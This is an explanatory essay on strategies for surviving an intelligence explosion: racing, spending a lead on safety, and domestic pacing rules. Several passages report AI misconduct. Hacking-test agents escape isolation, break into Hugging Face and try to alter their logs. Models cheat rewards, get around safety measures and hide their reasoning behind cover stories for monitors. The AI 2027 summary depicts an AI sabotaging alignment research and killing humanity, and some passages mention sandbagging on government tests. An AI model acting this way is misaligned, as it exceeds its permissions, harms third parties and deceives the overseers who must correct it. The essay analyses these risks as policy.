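# How we might survive an intelligence explosion: the main strategies and what each assumes

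## What an intelligence explosion is and what a strategy has to prevent

An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing speed-up in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that years of progress happen in months or less. The term comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines" and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit that this process can repeat. A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its predecessor at building AI.

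Good was hopeful about an intelligence explosion, but he expected it too early. In two lines quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he said that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and that its arrival within the twentieth century was "more probable than not".

Leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research, and a growing number of proposals address how to avoid a catastrophe if they succeed. Some would have the leading developer keep its lead and use some of that time for safety work. Others rely on domestic rules, the threat of sabotage, a slowdown that the United States and China could each verify, or a complete halt. Others focus on preparing society for the shock.

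### How AI research could feed on itself

A leading AI company employs a few thousand researchers and engineers and has a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI. (Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, after a standard Nvidia AI chip.) If the company develops an AI system that can do a good researcher's job, it can add more such researchers by copying the program, and run as many copies at once as its chips allow.

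*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. The group behind the paper includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that language models read and write. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems do, which nobody yet knows.

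The feedback loop begins when this workforce starts improving AI. It finds better algorithms, better training data and ways to run models with less compute. The next system is then more capable, or more copies of it can run on the same chips, so the workforce can do more to improve the system after that. Better chips would also help, but factories take years to build, whereas a company can use a software improvement almost at once, so most recent writing focuses on software. Several things slow this process: good ideas get harder to find, experiments use up compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a big training run takes months. How these effects balance is an empirical question, and the measurements so far are limited.

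Parts of the loop are already running. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase. Staff still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust, tasks at which Claude was much weaker. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Fully automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of researchers and engineers with little or no human help, would be a further step. AI researchers disagree about whether and when an intelligence explosion would follow, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

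Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates coding and AI capable of overpowering humanity, and its length is how long people have to react. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. Suppose the imaginary company leads by three months. In ordinary times that is a modest commercial advantage. But if its copied workforce makes progress ten times faster, three months of its work equals two and a half years at the old pace, and that becomes its lead over a rival that hasn't yet sped up. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

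Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, including when nobody is watching. In a workforce made up of copies of one system, every copy has the same flaws, and because the copies build the next generation, they can pass those flaws on. Ord warns that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it. Misalignment could also spread without any ill intent. Anthropic raises the possibility that the occasional misalignment in today's models compounds from one generation to the next, while people understand the systems less and less.

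### The catastrophes

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. The strategies are mostly meant to prevent four kinds of catastrophe.

One is misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals gain irreversible control over humanity's future. The usual argument is that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine this argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* and conclude that it is credible, though not established. A critic can reply that moderate power would serve most goals about as well as extreme power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a sufficiently superior system could disempower humanity,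 and would lose little and gain a lot by doing so.

No AI system has attempted anything on that scale, but some have gone beyond the limits people set for them. Chan and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company was running about 1,200 agents on hacking tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

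In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize power that nobody else can check. Would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but AI could replace many of them.

War between great powers could come before anyone has built a superintelligence. If a government believes that a rival's AI project will soon let the rival dominate it, the government has a reason to attack while it still can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such an attack is especially plausible when the rival cannot credibly promise not to dominate. Because the decision to attack depends on what the government believes, war could start even if the intelligence explosion would have stalled.

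A strategy also has to prevent misuse that causes mass casualties, for example by terrorists. The main worry is biology, because defence there is slower than attack. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person after another. Attack and defence are more evenly matched in computer security, because both can run at machine speed.

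Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two slower routes to disaster. In one, a series of disruptions weakens society until it collapses. In the other, decisions gradually pass to AI systems until people are no longer in control, even though each system is obedient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes among its "grand challenges" the lock-in of one group's values, the treatment of digital minds and the governance of space.

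Preventing one of these catastrophes can make another worse. Suppose the company from the earlier example solves alignment completely, so that its 20 million artificial researchers do exactly what their operators want. This removes the danger of a misaligned takeover, but it gives the operators, perhaps a handful of executives or officials, a workforce that never refuses an order. They could use it to stage a coup, which would be hard with AIs that pursued their own ends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse in this way, but they don't call the dilemma inescapable. The severity of the tradeoff depends on the technique and on the institutions around it, and they particularly emphasize good governance.

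### Why the same option can look wise or reckless

Researchers were listing options well before an intelligence explosion was close. In 2013, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed existing proposals and sorted them into action by society, external constraints on AI systems and the internal design of those systems. In *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, Dewey (2014) listed safety engineering, regulation and "radical solutions" such as extreme surveillance. Dewey judged a complete plan "probably too hard" and recommended building up knowledge and coordination instead.

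Dewey (2015) observed in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff* that if every AI project carries some risk of disaster, the chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. With an illustrative risk of 5% per project, the odds of surviving fourteen projects are below one half. A strategy therefore has to do more than get one careful company through safely, because a careless one may follow. Dewey found four classes of strategy that might end the danger for good: international coordination, an AI that acts as a sovereign in its own right, a human project that draws on AI's powers, and some other decisive technological advantage.

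Which current strategy seems sensible depends largely on four assumptions, and people who disagree about strategy often disagree about one of them.

How governments can respond depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts several years, a legislature can watch it begin, debate, pass a law and correct the law's mistakes. In a takeoff of a few months, only measures prepared beforehand will be of any use. Chan and colleagues take the cautious view that governments should have measures ready to activate as evidence comes in.

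The harder alignment is, the more of that time safety work would need. If a few extra months are enough, a company with a lead of a few months could solve the problem alone. If it takes decades, no company's lead would be long enough, and the remaining options are a long international slowdown or a halt. Alignment researchers may also need more capable AI, both to study and to help with their research, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the arguments for racing.

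It also matters whether rivals can check on each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how someone who favours racing sees the payoffs for two countries. If neither races, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. The two philosophers reject these payoffs because they think racing endangers the winner too. With reliable inspection, each side could hold back on condition that it saw the other doing the same. But inspection is hard. Anthropic notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

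The last assumption is about who can be trusted with power, since every strategy gives somebody more of it. Keeping a lead strengthens the leading company or its government. Rules and treaties strengthen the officials who decide which projects may proceed. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

### What someone who rejects a slowdown must believe

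In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks that futures in which AI does not wipe out humanity mostly fall into three groups. Progress may stall on some technical obstacle before AI can overpower people. Alignment may prove much easier than expected, or even come about by default. Or people may stop the AI race with a moratorium that lasts indefinitely or until safety is properly guaranteed.

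Häggström does not treat the three possibilities as exhaustive or mutually exclusive. Another disaster might happen before an AI one. The possibilities can also combine. For example, an obstacle that delays superintelligence until 2070 might give researchers the decades they need to solve a moderately difficult alignment problem. He takes all three seriously. He says that growth curves tend to flatten eventually, and he allows that everyone may be confused about alignment, which is a very hard question.

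Häggström argues that anyone who opposes stopping the race is implicitly relying on a stall or on easy alignment, and should say how heavily they rely on each. A critic might put the chance of a stall at 40% and, if progress continues, the chance of easy alignment at 75%. Even these fairly optimistic estimates leave a 15% chance (0.6 × 0.25) that progress continues and alignment is hard, in which case, on his scheme, only stopping the race averts disaster. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve.

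A critic could also argue that a halt is impossible, which Häggström dismisses as fatalism that helps to bring about what it predicts. A more careful version of this objection is that a slowdown might not work. Anthropic's authors would probably welcome one that did, but fear that without verification it would let the least cautious developers catch up. This objection depends on whether rivals can be checked, and it does not require optimism about alignment.

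The other is to argue that a slowdown would cause a different catastrophe, such as a government using its emergency powers over AI to entrench itself. Häggström's three headings help little with that argument, because they cover ways to avoid being killed by AI and leave out war and human takeover. He is aware of the gap, and writes that even with alignment solved he would not want the companies to proceed straight to superintelligence, partly because of the concentration of power.

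## Keeping the lead and spending part of it on safety

Staying ahead is the strategy closest to what the leading AI companies are already doing. Its defenders usually accept that superintelligence is dangerous, but they expect somebody to build it anyway, and they want whoever does to be careful and to have time to spare for safety work.

### The case for moving fast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years, and he thought the resulting superintelligence would decide wars. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with better technology quickly routed one of the world's largest armies. He wanted democracies to hold that advantage, so he urged the American government to protect AI companies' secrets from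 Chinese spies and eventually to take charge of developing superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner argued that a lead also improves safety, because a developer two years ahead of its rival can stop when something looks wrong, while one two months ahead has no margin for safety.

The Trump administration made racing official policy in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its reasons were more conventional than Aschenbrenner's. It argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The administration planned to remove regulations, build data centres and power supplies faster, and export American AI to allies. It also recommended research into how models work internally and tests of frontier models for national security risks, but it did not propose slowing down for either.

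The companies' motives are mixed. Marks, an AI researcher whose warnings Fortune (2026) reported, said that companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public.

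The fear of competitors has some basis. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for certain purposes in early 2026, the Pentagon cut its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) treats this as a general problem with competition, because when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

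A lost contract is weak evidence about research, though, because a trailing developer that quickly takes over a customer may still depend on the leader for ideas. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed forecasts, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If he is right, slowing the leader also slows the follower, so the leader can pause for longer than its measured lead before the follower catches up.

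The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, offers a commercial reason for wanting a front-runner. Monitoring a model during training costs money, and so does delaying when something looks risky. A company can afford these things only if it has a lead over the trailing firms and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent of the sponsorship.)

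Another argument is that researchers learn about safety by building AI systems. Anthropic has said since 2023 that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, so people without access to such systems can't study them. When agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking tests, researchers got a real example of AI escaping its limits, which they could not have had without the model. But the break-in harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

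The last consideration is that the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines, would arrive sooner. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, by the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), takes this further than most. It argues that AI progress currently depends on huge investment and investors frighten easily, so a pause would probably end the boom and be hard to reverse. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The argument holds only if the pause would be permanent and the risk is moderate. A five-year pause that ended on schedule would only delay the benefits by five years.

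In *Plan A* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project criticizes *Situational Awareness*, the Action Plan and two papers from the companies: OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* and *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He says none of these proposals has had anything like the step-by-step public test his team gave its own plan. In his view, they are abstract enough to fit many futures, which makes it hard to see where they would fail.

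### Racing and spending the lead

A company in front can race on to superintelligence while devoting a small part of its staff and compute to safety. Or it can spend its lead, which means that it stops advancing when its AI systems are close to doing all of its research, and puts those systems to work on safety until a rival is about to catch up.

In October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander prominently defended using a lead for safety work in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026). He would prefer a global pause lasting decades, but if governments fail to agree on one, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. If two such companies are level with each other and two months ahead of everyone else, they have two months for alignment research. They would then release a superintelligence, which they hope is aligned, just before a less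 careful company could release one. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but says it is hard to think of a better one for a world without a global pause.

Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters want careful companies to stop now whatever their rivals do, and want worried employees to resign. Alexander thinks this would give up the fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

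In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that spending the lead amounts in practice to racing, because the careful companies must first go as fast as they can to widen it. Until the final pause, he argues, they behave just like a nationalist who only wants to win. He also objects that any developer can believe it is the good one and should therefore get there first. If they all act on that belief, the result is the race they were worried about.

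Alexander answers that he wants bargaining to come first, in a passage Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange even that. But this doesn't address the years before the pause, when the plan calls for the careful companies to be as far ahead as possible. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that advancing capabilities uses up the time everyone has left, and that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

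The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes a middle course in which one frontier company stops its capability research on terms it chooses, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and invites others to follow. If nobody does, it resumes training. The company would lose some of its lead, but it would find out whether its rivals were willing to stop. Those who argue for racing assume they are not.

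### What a three-month lead would buy

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much safety research a lead might pay for. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when AI takes over nearly all of its research. Research now goes ten times as fast as it did with human staff, and a quarter of the company's compute goes to safety. Call the research that the whole company could do in a month before automation an "ordinary month". If output is proportional to compute, the company gets:

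3 months × 10 × ¼ = 7.5 ordinary months of safety research

A company that races gets the same 7.5 months of safety work, but it uses the other three quarters of its compute for capabilities. This produces 22.5 ordinary months of progress, so its safety researchers finish with a system nearly two years more advanced than the one they started on. A company that is spending its lead uses that compute for something else, such as serving customers, so its researchers study a system that doesn't change. If it can stop serving customers for three months and devote all its compute to safety, it gets 30 ordinary months of safety work.

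Output may not be proportional to compute. Larsen reports an estimate that cutting research compute tenfold would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same pattern held for safety research and for smaller cuts, having only a quarter of the compute would slow the work roughly threefold. The company would then get about ten ordinary months instead of 7.5.

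The tenfold speed matters more. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) counts the time that experiments take when it estimates how much AI speeds up research. An estimate based only on how fast the AI thinks would be too high. In a ten-week safety project, for example, researchers might think for five weeks and wait five weeks for experiments to run. AI that thinks ten times faster cuts the thinking to half a week but doesn't shorten the wait, so the project takes 5.5 weeks. Research is then 1.8 times as fast, and the company's gain falls from 7.5 ordinary months to about 1.4. Even instantaneous thinking would raise the gain only to 1.5.

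| Assumptions (a quarter of compute on safety) | Safety research gained, in ordinary months |
|---|---|
| Three-month lead, all research ten times faster | 7.5 |
| Rival only two months behind | 5 |
| Three-month lead, but experiments take half the time and do not speed up | 1.4 |
| Rival two months behind and experiments do not speed up | 0.9 |

The bottom row is less than the company could have done in a single month before automation if it had put everything into safety.

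The timing of the pause also matters. If the rival follows the same path three months later, the company can delay the pause without shrinking its lead, and the AIs doing its research will be more capable when the pause begins. Alexander therefore wants the company to pause at the last moment, when its AI is on the brink of superintelligence. But a more capable AI is also more dangerous if it is misaligned, and the company has to recognise that moment before it passes.

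The leader must also know how far behind its rival is, which is hard to judge because rivals keep their best models private. And it can lose its lead suddenly if someone steals its model.

Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps restart a training run with a different design, but a company can use a three-month lead only once. He also points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a clever misaligned system might hide its flaws until it no longer needed to, in which case tests during the pause would not find them. He thinks the safety work will probably take more than a year, though people disagree about whether AI could do enough of it in less time.

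### AI 2027 and its two endings

The best-known case against racing is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They stressed that it was a forecast, not a recommendation. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to reach general human ability, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. By early 2026, its algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. A year later, its AI is close to automating all of the company's coding. China then steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and cuts OpenBrain's lead to a few months. During 2027, the AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence. It also becomes more misaligned. Early versions sometimes do things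 people did not want, and later ones have goals of their own.

Company staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, but the company carries on. Someone resigns and leaks a memo about the warning signs to *The New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

In one ending they keep racing. The AI designs its successors and gives them its own goals. Government and industry come to rely on it, and in 2028 robots begin building more robots. The United States and China agree to end their rivalry by putting a jointly designed AI in charge of both sides' interests, but the two AIs that design it are both misaligned. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

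In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months, which is too little time to test whether the new method works, but it does. There is a similar deal with China, whose AI is still misaligned, but this time the American AI is on humanity's side.

The happy ending of *AI 2027* is an example of spending the lead on safety. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that all the authors would agree that the characters could not be confident of success. The team tried for some time to write a better ending, in which people survive even if alignment takes longer than two or three months, but every version required geopolitical assumptions that they found unrealistic.

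A story can't show that events will go this way, and many details are guesses. Lifland recalls putting the probability that the AI would develop the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%. A reader who expects takeoff to last five years, or who thinks misaligned systems would reveal their misalignment, has good reason to expect something milder. It is harder to dismiss the committee's problem of having to weigh an ambiguous warning against a rival who is visibly close. Irving notes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence, and this applies as much to a plan for a last-minute pause as to the conditional pause he favours.

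### Loss of control, dictatorship and war

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel that does make a recommendation. *AI 2040* describes a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. The group's case for a deal starts with its objections to racing.

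The group's main objection is that it does not expect humans to keep effective control of AI systems that become superintelligent during a race. Kokotajlo argues in the 80,000 Hours interview that people could not keep up with the pace of change, would have little experience with the new systems and would not understand much of what they did. Spending the lead on safety is meant to address this, but the group expects the winner to have little lead and doubts that it would slow down by itself.

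Defenders of the companies can point to occasions when a front-runner held back. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since said that the company will withhold further scaling by itself if necessary, according to a paraphrase in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but he added that OpenAI can't do it alone.

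But delaying a release is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, because a model that stays inside the company can still help build the next one. The same month, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using it "heavily" for coding and for generating data. To give up some of its lead for safety, a company would have to stop that work too, and neither of these cases shows a company doing so.

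Decker replies instead that he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would give the leading companies time to learn. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so much of their disagreement is about timing.

The second objection is that this strategy could lead to dictatorship. Even if a company did align its AI, one person or a tiny group would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of the options the AI presented to them would amount to taking over the world. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. The Project agrees that choosing the lesser evil is generally right, but it won't recommend a strategy with so high a chance of ending in extinction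 or a global dictatorship.

Aschenbrenner replied that the government should be in charge. He trusted constitutional checks and a military chain of command more than he trusted the chief executive of a start-up. But obedient AI systems would weaken those checks, so before the lead became decisive, a government project would need new checks on whoever gave the AI its instructions.

Kokotajlo also ranks a third world war among the main dangers, since the losing country might strike first. Aschenbrenner's answer was that once America was clearly winning, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the spread of the technology. He thought China would accept because it would know that it had lost. The plan is weakest just before that point, when China can see that it is falling behind and still has the means to act.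 America would also need to make a promise that China could believe even though nobody could enforce it.

### What employees told Axios

Both versions of the strategy require a company to keep control of the most capable AI in the world while it works out how to make it safe. In November 2026 *Axios* reported that many people at the two leading companies doubt whether they can. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely.

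According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude for his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is already public. The sources also said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

They gave two technical reasons. First, the companies train their models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully",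 and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

The staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Some would keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only selected uses, for example in science. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profit first.

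OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Its spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a problem for the lead strategy because a company spending its lead would have its most capable AI running its safety research internally. If the AI can deceive the people who check its work, extra months of that work are worth much less than one would estimate by counting the months.

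The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. "Many employees" could also mean a small minority of a large staff. But some have said similar things under their own names. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was right.

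## Pacing development through domestic rules and company agreement

Domestic pacing means rules or agreements within one country that limit how fast its companies advance AI capabilities. A company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a less careful rival. A law that slowed every company in the country would remove that problem at home, and the United States could pass one without first persuading China. Supporters mostly treat domestic pacing as a first step. The United States would slow its own companies, learn how to do it well, and then try to extend the slowdown abroad.

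### From the June warning to the September proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic described its progress in automating research and said that the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that he doubted the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree.

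After the Hugging Face break-in came to light in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures on its second day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on 2 August. The signers, who included OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the letter in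 similar terms, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed an explicit condition for pacing. Government would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research, and a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move compute and staff to safety work or to putting existing AI to use.

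In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued unconditionally in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

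Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government help because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.

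Altman and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Giansiracusa had expected less of Musk, though praising an essay does not commit either man to act.

Chan and colleagues, including Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published their paper two weeks later. They want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside the companies. Embedded auditors would supervise the work, and companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast capabilities are growing, how they divide research spending and whether AI helps make high-stakes research decisions. They also want governments to prepare ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, such as a speed limit on capabilities growth, the power to shut down dangerous experiments and a requirement to do AI research on networks cut off from the internet.

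The authors wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*), so their signatures don't commit either company. They also say that an intelligence explosion is far from certain (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*), but they argue for acting early because there may be no time to act once one begins.

### Four ways to set the pace

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed account of how a government could pace AI development. It sets out four mechanisms, based on "the better part of a week" of work, and calls them tentative.

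The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues think it could impose this today with almost no preparation, and they intend it as a stopgap until better rules allow training to resume. A company might try to evade the pause by disguising research as customer work, for example by selling computing time to a friendly firm that does the research for it. Its staff could also keep devising better algorithms to try when the pause ends.

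Another option is to let training continue on much less compute. For example, each company would have to devote at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check the split. Their hardest job would be telling safety research from capabilities research, since one experiment can serve both. Lifland and colleagues would avoid most of these judgments by making companies publish the code and results of work done on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that slipped capabilities research into that share would be using its own compute to produce results its competitors could use too.

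But a company that has to publish its safety experiments will be reluctant to use its best code in them, so the results may apply less well to its best models. The safety share would therefore start at about 5% and rise as the auditors worked out the details. Some capabilities research would get through anyway. Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that it amounts to another 5% of compute, which doubles the effective total. Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests the government uses to judge whether the shares are strict enough. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, to bring out any hidden abilities.

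Kokotajlo asked the Senate for a simpler version on 30 September. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) cites estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half their compute on AI research and development, and suggests reducing this to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the rest for safety research and to serve customers at lower prices. Larsen estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion about sixfold. If smaller cuts follow the same pattern, Kokotajlo's fivefold cut would slow it roughly 3.5 times, so a one-year takeoff would last about three and a half years.

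He also proposed checking whether the companies are really pacing development by seeing whether the trend lines of their progress towards automated research bend downwards. He told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed on the need to pace but had not yet meaningfully done so.

The third mechanism directly limits the feedback loop by restricting which models a company may use for AI research. One version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it, and a misaligned model could not sabotage research or shape its successor until the nine months had passed. The rule would hardly slow research if AI contributes little to it, as sceptics expect, but it would slow research much more in a fast takeoff, when a nine-month-old model would be far behind the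 newest one.

Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be useful but easy to abuse, so Lifland and colleagues suggest doing without them if they prove too complicated.

Amodei has since proposed a shorter wait. In the sequel to his essay, published on 30 November, he asked for a law that would keep a significantly more capable model out of capabilities research for 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports his group's projections for such a law starting in January 2027. The median projected delay is about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The waits add up over successive models, but research continues with the older model during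 each one. The projections assume that the rule would cover every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Without that coverage, a company could make many small upgrades, none significant enough to trigger the wait.

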